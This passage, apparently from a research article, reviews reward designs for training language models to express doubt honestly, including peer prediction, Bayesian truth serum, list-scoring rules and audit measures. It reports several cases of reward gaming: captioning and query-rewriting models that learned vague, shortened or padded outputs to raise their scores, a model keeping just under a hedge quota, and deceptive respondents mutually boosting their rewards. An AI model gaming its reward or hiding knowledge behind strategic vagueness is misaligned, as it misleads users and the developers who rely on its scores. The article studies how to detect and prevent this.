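Using the model's own vote as the reward clearly failed for Qwen on TriviaQA, because Qwen was often confidently wrong. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time, so the reward favored answers that were wrong more often than not. The trained model abstained on just 12% of new questions. Raising the agreement threshold to 27 samples brought its score back to the level reached by training with the answer key.

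A designer needs some questions with known answers to choose the cut. Across 20 settings, the vote was never more than a point below the answer key as long as the cut was at most two samples below the break-even point in the table and at most twelve above it. Yue and Vance derived this range from the same runs, so those runs don't test it. A hundred labelled questions may be too few to find the break-even point. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the break-even point was 29, but most estimates from random sets of 100 questions fell between 15 and 31.

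That suggests setting the cut somewhat above the estimate, but a very strict vote makes models withhold answers they know. When all 32 samples had to agree, Qwen refused to give 24% of the former capitals it knew, and Llama refused to give 59%.

A second model's judgments would not have given much warning of low accuracy. The Qwen judge accepted 77% of the answers just above the cutoff on TriviaQA, where 47% were right, and 59% on PopQA, where 65% were right.

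Majority voting over the model's own samples doesn't score hedges. It accepts any reply that contains the majority answer (the key), so "I think it was 1358" earns the same as "It was 1358". A vague answer normally earns 0, less than "I don't know", because it doesn't match the key. But vague answers more easily reach the 20 votes needed to become the key. If the untrained model names 1358 in 60% of its samples, 1358 gets only about 19 votes. If it instead says "the 14th century" 30 times, that phrase becomes the key, and naming the year earns nothing.

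### Counting votes during training

Yue and Vance fixed the key before training began, so the model could not change it. If a designer recounts the votes during training, the model can raise its reward by giving the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is true.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu et al., 2026) uses agreement during training but checks it against an answer key. The reward for a right answer is the share of the other answers that agree with it, and the reward for a wrong answer is the share that disagree. Suppose the right answer is 1358, and five of eight answers give it while three give 1385. Each right answer agrees with four of the other seven, so its reward is 0.57. Each wrong answer disagrees with five of the other seven, so its reward is higher, at 0.71. Yu and colleagues therefore add a point for being right, which raises the reward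 for each right answer to 1.57.

After this training, agreement among a model's answers better predicted whether they were right. For a Llama model, the average calibration error over four question sets fell from 0.173 to 0.108, compared with 0.163 using the method of Damani and colleagues. But the confidence comes from sampling several answers, so the developer still has to add it to the reply.

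Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models to be consistent across many kinds of related questions. They too recommend combining consistency with a loss or reward based on true answers, to rule out trivial solutions.

### Paying an answer for what it predicts

Peer prediction rewards an answer for the information it gives about someone else's answer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for opinions that nobody can verify. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) explains that their method uses one person's report to predict another's and scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule.

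Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the idea to language models. Two models answer a question separately, and a third, the predictor, estimates how likely the second answer is before and after seeing the first. The first model earns

reward = ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer)

With more respondents or predictors, the score adds up over all of them.

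Suppose ten years, all medieval, are equally likely for the charter. Each model names the right year 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Without seeing the first answer, the predictor gives each year a 10% chance of being the second answer. If the first model says 1358, the chance that the second does too rises to

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.4/9) = 0.378

and the chance of each other year falls to 0.069. The first model then earns ln(0.378/0.1) = 1.33 if the second says 1358 and ln(0.069/0.1) = −0.37 if it doesn't, which averages 0.27.

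The table compares this with other replies, for a predictor that takes stated confidence at face value and reads "certainly" as 99%.

| First model's reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| "It was 1358, with 60% confidence." | 0.27 |
| "It was certainly 1358." | 0.18 |
| "It dates from the medieval period." | 0 |
| A year picked at random, "with 60% confidence" | −0.20 |

The honest hedge gets the highest reward. The vague reply gets the same reward as "I don't know", because neither helps predict the second answer. This method resembles the reader-based reward of Band and colleagues, but it uses another model's answer instead of an answer key.

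A predictor that ignores hedges would give "It was 1358" and "I think it was 1358" the same 0.27. If it treats every year as 60% reliable, the rule becomes an abstention threshold, and naming a year scores higher than "I don't know" when that year has more than about a 31% chance of being right.

### When honesty is the best reply

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem extends a result by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu. It assumes that all respondents and predictors share the same beliefs about how everyone's honest answers are related. Under this assumption, no respondent can gain on average by answering dishonestly if the others are honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives anyone a higher reward.

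The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. With honest respondents, the average reward equals the mutual information between their answers, which is 0.27 in the example. Changing an answer or leaving out detail cannot raise the mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, built a family of payment rules on this property.

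Relabelling is an exception. If every respondent swapped 1358 and 1385, their answers would still predict one another equally well. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves that relabelled answers also score the same as honest ones under a related reward. A model that starts out using words normally is unlikely to learn such a swap, because a partial switch would score worse than either normal usage or a complete swap.

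The second theorem drops the assumption of identical beliefs. Honesty is then nearly the best reply if there are enough respondents and predictors, all drawn from the same population, and their beliefs don't differ too widely. Suppose there are four possible answers and both of the theorem's measures of variation in belief equal 1. The formula then requires about 1,500 respondents and as many predictors to guarantee with 95% probability that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by being dishonest. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four respondents and one predictor, so any success there is empirical evidence, with little support from the theorem.

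In both theorems, an honest answer is one the respondent believes, which may still be false.

### Bayesian truth serum

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method requires the designer to know what respondents believe about one another's answers. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks them instead. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score for the answer is

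ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is geometric. A second score, based on the log rule, rewards accurate predictions.

If 40% of respondents say 1358 and the average prediction was 25%, that answer earns ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% say 1385, which earns ln(0.6/0.75) = −0.22 because the average prediction was 75%. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people predicted. This can happen when people who know the right date also know that the wrong one is popular.

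*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the serum as a GRPO reward to make models stick to their answers when a user disagrees. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, answered each true-or-false question 64 times to form the group. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training with an answer key gave similar results.

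It is less clear that the serum's logic was responsible. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues say their theory can't explain this. The serum changed little on these questions with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

The serum doesn't score hedges either. In "True, and 60% of people would say true", the 60% is a prediction about other people's answers, and a model could be certain of its own answer while expecting most people to get it wrong. The true-or-false format also left no room for vague answers.

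### Peer prediction on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields, with models from 135 million to 405 billion parameters. For the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

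This training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a judge model with 7 billion parameters restored less. But the same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can undo deliberate damage, but gives little reason to expect that it would make a normal model more truthful.

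Peer prediction exposed deception best when the predictor was much weaker than the respondents. It still worked when the respondents were over 100 times larger than the predictor, while judge models did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor has to rely on the first answer because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more than a stronger predictor's.

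The results are different for ordinary mistakes. The table shows how strongly individual answers' scores correlated with whether the answers were right, for respondents with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

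Scores tend to correlate only weakly with a right-or-wrong label, but the sign of the correlation still matters. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. A designer who has a judge of that size and isn't worried about deliberate deception would do better to use the judge.

The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method therefore has the least support for questions that depend on recall, like the one about the charter.

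These results don't show how hedging affects the reward. Qiu and colleagues had a model remove caveats from deceptive answers to make them harder to detect, so most of the remaining caveats were in honest answers. The predictor also had to predict the other respondent's whole answer, typically 300 to 1,000 words including the reasoning. Adding "I think" before a year would hardly affect that score. A designer who wants to reward hedging should ask the second respondent for only the year.

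### When respondents make the same mistakes

When models are rewarded for agreeing, a shared error earns the same reward as a shared correct answer. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time on questions with four options. If they erred independently and chose wrong options at random, an answer they agreed on would be right 87% of the time. If they chose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both erred, this would fall to 79%, and it would fall further if they tended to err on the same questions.

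*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Using models from different makers reduces this overlap only a little, because more accurate models shared more errors even when their makers and designs differed.

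Adding respondents doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often didn't select the right answer. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

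These studies test whether voting finds better answers, but a reward for doubt only needs agreement to indicate when an answer is likely to be right. The models' own votes met that standard in five of six cases, without making the models more knowledgeable. Many confident errors remained, however. On questions where at least 20 of 32 samples had agreed on a wrong answer, models trained on their own vote still gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, and even models trained with the answer key did so 50% of the time.

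Prelec's Bayesian truth serum can favor a better-informed minority, but only if some respondents know something the others don't. In Mytsyk and colleagues' experiment, all 64 respondents were samples from one model. If that model has learned the wrong date, no sample has better information.

### When everyone gives the same empty answer

A reward of 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement favors vague answers. Two models that both date the charter as "medieval" always agree and earn 1, while two models that each give their best guess at the year agree 38% of the time and earn 0.38 on average.

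One remedy is to reward agreement more when the answer is rare. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the Peer Truth Serum, which divides the reward for a match by the answer's frequency on similar questions. If 90% of replies about town charters are "medieval" and 1% are "1358", a match earns 1.1 for the first and 100 for the second. With a 38% chance of a match, the year has an expected reward of 38, while "medieval" can earn at most 1.1.

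Peer prediction gives no reward when every model always answers "medieval", because the predictor already predicts that answer. A single model can't raise its reward by naming a year, since the others' replies stay equally predictable. Honest answers would earn every model a higher reward, but training may never lead to them. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a unanimous group whose members all predict unanimity gets zero reward and no training signal, so a model that reaches this point stays there. Two of their 26 runs collapsed onto a single answer.

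Dishonest respondents can also support each other. With four respondents and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, Qiu and colleagues found that deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the respondents were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers usually still scored higher. Starting from a mostly honest model reduces the risk, but copies of one model change together during training, so a designer should keep checking some answers against known facts.

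Vague replies can earn a positive reward if models use them only on hard questions. Suppose half the questions are hard, and both models recognize them but the predictor doesn't. If both models are vague on exactly those questions, one vague reply raises the chance of another from 50% to 100% and earns ln 2, or 0.69. If both instead say "I think" and give their best guess at the year, the hedge earns the same 0.69 and the year adds 0.27. Honest hedging earns a higher reward, but vagueness still earns enough for a model to settle into it. Asking the second respondent for a year on every question removes most of the reward for vagueness, because there is then no second vague reply to predict.

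## Telling honest hedges from strategic vagueness

After training, a model may use "I think" far more often. It may have learned to flag its weak answers, or it may only have learned which phrases protect its score. Either habit can raise the reward, so the designer needs separate tests, on questions with confirmed answers, to tell them apart.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% on the other 40, of which 6 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Model B's users can tell which 40 answers most need checking.

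The Brier score separates them. Written as a loss, it comes to 0.24 for Model A and 0.105 for Model B. To see why, sort the answers into groups with the same stated confidence c. Let o be the share of right answers in a group and m the share in the whole set. With each group weighted by its size,

loss = average of (c − o)² − average of (o − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first term measures miscalibration and is zero for both models. The second, resolution, measures how much the groups differ in accuracy. Model A has only one group, so its resolution is zero. Model B's is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135. The last term depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.24 for both.

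Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can make the calibration error as small as they like without any expertise. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) adds that randomized strategies can achieve calibration with no knowledge of what produces the outcomes. Miscalibration is also the easier fault to repair. If answers marked 90% are right 75% of the time, the developer can display 75% instead, but relabelling cannot split Model A's single group into good and bad answers.

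The same calculation works for verbal hedges, with hedged and unhedged answers as the two groups. Figures from Sadi and colleagues imply that their models hedged about 17% of their answers, which gives a resolution of about 0.008. That is 3% of the maximum possible at their accuracy, compared with 56% for Model B.

Training can improve calibration without improving resolution. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the reward of Damani and colleagues. The calibration error fell, but stated confidence got no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The model kept using a few high values and merely shifted between them. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath benchmark than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

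The cause seems to be how the model talked before training. In three open models that Wang and colleagues sampled, fewer than 5% of answers stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward statements that the model makes. The researchers prove that, for a model that picks from a fixed set of confidence values, training pushes on each value in proportion to how often the model already states it. If "30%" would be the honest figure but the model states it once in 200 answers, that figure gets very little reinforcement.

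One remedy is to fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for every confidence value before reinforcement learning. This improved both calibration and ranking with all five reward methods tested.

A test has to compare confidence on wrong answers with confidence on right ones, because looking only at wrong answers can mislead too. After the training by Guo and colleagues, few wrong answers still came with high confidence. But a model that stated its overall accuracy of about 36% as its confidence in every answer would have had no high-confidence wrong answers, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

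### Answers that name several possibilities

A model can also hedge by giving more than one answer. Suppose it gives 1358 a 60% chance of being the right date, 1385 a 25% chance, and all other years a combined 15%. If the grader accepts any reply containing the right date, "It was 1358 or 1385" scores 0.85 on average, while "1358" alone scores 0.6. Each further year raises the average a little, and a list of all medieval years would always get full marks.

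*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) deliberately uses this kind of reward to train models to give several distinct candidates, but its prompts ask for a set number. Without a limit, the model lists more and more candidates. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports rewarding a model for reproducing the points in human critiques without penalizing extra ones, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. A score that also counted precision worked for a while, but later in training the model started repeating identical critiques.

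The usual correction is to give longer lists less credit. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) describes several ways to do this for classifiers that may return more than one class. If a list of s items contains the correct answer, precision gives it a credit of 1/s, and the F1 measure gives it 2/(1 + s). The table applies both to the charter, along with a fixed credit of 0.8 for a correct pair.

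| Credit for a correct pair | "It was 1358." | "It was 1358 or 1385." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any list containing the truth) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.67 (F1) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 (precision) | 0.60 | 0.43 |

If a list of s candidates earns 1/s credit for containing the right answer, its expected score never beats that of the best single guess, because adding a less likely candidate can't raise the average probability per candidate. This removes the incentive to pad the list, but also any reason to mention a serious alternative. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) illustrates another drawback with two doctors who must decide whether patients are healthy or diseased. "Doctor random" guesses, and "doctor vacuous" always answers "healthy or diseased". Both average half a point per patient, although a risk-averse hospital manager should prefer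 the doctor who admits ignorance. Some researchers therefore give between 0.65 and 0.8 points to a pair that contains the right answer.

That generosity is risky when training a language model. With a credit of 0.8, doctor vacuous earns 0.8 points per patient without examining anyone, more than a doctor who commits to a diagnosis and is right three times in four. The credit also sets a fixed threshold for hedging, much like an abstention bonus. At 0.8, naming a second candidate raises the expected score if it is more than a quarter as likely as the first. At 0.65, it has to be more than about half as likely. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) notes that a program can quickly find the best list for one popular family of such credits, so a designer can check in advance which lists a given credit would favour.

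Scoring stated probabilities avoids the threshold. The designer asks for a confidence in each year named, applies the formula of Damani and colleagues to each and adds up the results. An honest confidence of p earns p² on average, so

- "1358, confidence 60%" earns 0.36;
- "1358 with 60% or 1385 with 25%" earns 0.36 + 0.0625, or about 0.42;
- "1358 or 1385, equally likely", read as 42.5% each, earns 0.36.

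Mentioning the rival date helps only if the answer also includes its probability. Adding a year with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.0001 points, so padding the list with unlikely years gains almost nothing. The grader has to merge duplicates. It must also accept only years as candidates, because otherwise "the medieval period, confidence 100%" would earn a full point.

### Two cases where training produced vagueness

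Hypothetical examples of strategic vagueness are easy to construct. In two projects, one on image captions and one on video search, models actually learned something close to it.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write long descriptions of images. In one version, a Gemini model scored each caption from 0 to 10 against the image. The reward climbed quickly and invented details became rarer, but the captions also got much shorter and left out more of what the image showed. On a captioning benchmark, the score for stating how many objects were present fell from 44.1 before this training to 31.1 afterward. When the judge also had a reference caption, the score fell less, to 37.0.

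The judge's instructions already penalized "strategic hedging" where the image was clear. They also penalized invented details more than omissions, and that rule probably mattered more, because a caption that doesn't count the chairs can't get the number wrong. A designer who writes a rule against hedging should therefore expect the model to drop the claim instead of stating it firmly.

The researchers' own method has the judge compare the caption with a reference caption, list the differences and check each one against the image. Both omissions and inventions therefore count as errors. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral score, since full marks would favour captions that say little. The score for object counts rose to 49.8 with the version of the reward that also compares the caption's errors with the reference's.

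They also added a penalty for hedging phrases. A program counts expressions such as "possibly", "might be" and "red or blue", and allows one per 90 words. Each extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 180-word caption with seven hedges has five too many, so it keeps 61% of its reward.

In the appendix, the researchers compare training with and without this penalty. Captions had 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words without it and 0.89 with it. The second figure is just under the quota of about 1.1, which suggests that the model learned how many hedges it could use without being penalized. But the captions didn't become clearly more accurate. Invented details fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which are small changes on a test of 160 images. The comparison also doesn't separate hedges about plainly visible details from hedges about blurred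 ones, so the penalty may have removed both.

The second case comes from TikTok. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries, using the last video the user watched as context. No one can say which rewrite is right, so the reward comes from the search engine's relevance model. The reward rises when that model scores the rewrite as more relevant to videos users went on to click than to videos they ignored.

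During a pilot, the rewriter learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. For "jaguar", it might mention the animal, the car and the football team. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to texts that shared more words with a video, and clicked videos tended to cover more of the possible meanings than ignored ones. Naming every meaning therefore raised the reward, just as answering "1358 or 1385" does with a lenient grader. The relevance model also read only the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so anything after that could not lower the reward.

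All the measures derived from the reward kept improving, but the team noticed the problem because they were also tracking the average length of the rewrites and the share that hit the length limit. They then added a mild penalty of about 3% of the reward for rewrites that reach the limit. The table compares two models trained on the same week of data.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
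| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The relevance score in the last row doesn't include the penalty, so the shorter rewrites did match the clicked videos better. Wen, Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining rewrites still listed several meanings. A length limit also suits search queries, which are naturally short, better than answers, where a hedge like "1358 or 1385" is only two words longer than "1358".

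### Why counting hedges taxes honest doubt

A penalty on hedging words is the same whether or not the doubt is justified. The list in *ClaimDiff-RL* includes "about" and "approximately", which are often the most accurate words for the size of a crowd. The quota allows some hedges without penalty in long captions, but none in a one-sentence answer. A vague sentence such as "The charter dates from the medieval period" avoids the penalty because it contains no hedging words.

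Under the five-outcome scoring described earlier, hedging was the best reply in the charter example, with an average score of 0.1. A penalty of 0.2 points per hedge lowers that average to −0.1, so the model scores better by saying "I don't know". If the penalty is more than a sixth of a point, hedging is never the best reply, whatever the model's confidence.

Multiplying the reward by a penalty factor, as *ClaimDiff-RL* does, works only because its rewards are never negative. With the five-outcome points, multiplying by 0.905 would turn the −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer into −0.45, so the penalty would reward extra hedging on wrong answers.

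### Rewarding what the answer covers

A better approach is to make vagueness costly by rewarding the facts an answer supplies. Luo and colleagues score long answers this way in their tests. If an answer makes N claims, a search supports S of them, and a good answer should contain K supported claims, the score for S up to K is

score = 2S/(N + K)

This score combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported, S/N, with the share of the expected facts that it gives, S/K. With K = 15, an answer with ten supported claims and no others scores 0.8, while an answer with only one true generality scores 0.125.

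Adding a claim with probability p of being right raises the average score when p is above S/(N + K), which is half the current score. For the answer with ten supported claims, that threshold is 0.4, so the charter's date, with p = 0.6, is worth including. Leaving it out would have scored better on the accuracy term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used.

Length would have been a poor measure of vagueness, because penalizing short answers would have counted against the model that scored best. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning shortened Qwen3-14B's answers by 61% but raised its score from 67.5 to 73.1, because the model dropped claims it had marked as unreliable. Training the same model to abstain instead cut the score to 44.2.

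An answer can still raise its coverage score by including facts nobody asked for, as the one about Leon Wildes did. A checklist like that of Li, Wang and colleagues is harder to game. The designer also still needs a score for stated confidence to reward honest hedging, because coverage doesn't reward doubt.

### Rewarding what a reader can do with the answer

Rewards based on a reader's beliefs, such as the one from Band and colleagues, deal with coverage and confidence together. A related idea is to reward the decisions the reader then makes. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes an earlier method, CapRL, which rewards a caption if a language model that can't see the image can answer questions from it. A caption that omits the number of chairs fails a question about that number, however carefully it is worded.

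Doubt matters only if readers face decisions with different stakes. Suppose one reader can enter the charter's date in a quiz, where a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Another can engrave it on a plaque, where a right date also gains 1 but a wrong one loses 2. Either can do nothing and get 0. The first reader should answer if they are more than 50% confident in the date, but the second should engrave it only if they are more than about 67% confident.

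| Reply | Quiz | Plaque | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1358, with 60% confidence" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "It was 1358." | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| "It dates from the medieval period." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the honest hedge helps one reader without misleading the other. It would earn the same reward as the vague reply if only the plaque decision counted, and the same as the bluff if only the quiz decision counted, so a single kind of decision can't distinguish it from both.

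This reward is harder to diagnose than a list of checked claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* objects that such rewards can hide which statement led to success or failure. Such rewards also require someone who knows the true date.

### Auditing the trained model

The designer should run the model from before and after training on the same questions, and someone has to decide which replies are vague. Judge models can help if their prompt defines strategic vagueness. Srivastav and colleagues instructed models to answer some questions evasively. GPT-4.1 caught 77% of the evasive replies when given such a definition, but 4% when the prompt asked only about manipulation in general. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on which replies were vague (kappa 0.59), so a clear definition with examples matters for people too.

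Those evasive replies were also blatant. Vagueness that a model learns in training may be harder to spot, especially if the judge's approval was part of the reward.

Tracking simple statistics that play no part in the reward also helps. In five months of weekly retraining, the CoRe team rejected four of 20 new models. Three of the four would have passed on the reward measures alone, but the team caught them with separate checks on length, cut-offs and how predictable the wording was.

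Four measurements cover most of what can go wrong with hedging:

- Hedge rate on right and wrong answers. If training raises it from 20% to 50% on both, the model has learned to hedge in general. If it hedges 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the hedges are useful. Vague replies need their own count, because a model that replaces false dates with "medieval" will otherwise just look more accurate.
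- Refusals by kind of question. The overall rate can hide a lost category, as with the capitals of former states. The designer should count vague replies by category in the same way.
- Specific claims per answer. The count should cover the names, dates and numbers that the question calls for, and how many of them are right. If the count falls while the number of right ones holds steady, the model has dropped its errors. If both fall together, it is saying less of what it knows.
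- Answers when abstention is blocked. The designer takes a sample of the refusals and vague replies and asks again, this time requiring a year and a confidence. If the model then names the right year six times in ten, its first reply withheld something the user could have used. If it does no better than picking a medieval year at random, "medieval" was an honest account of what it knew.
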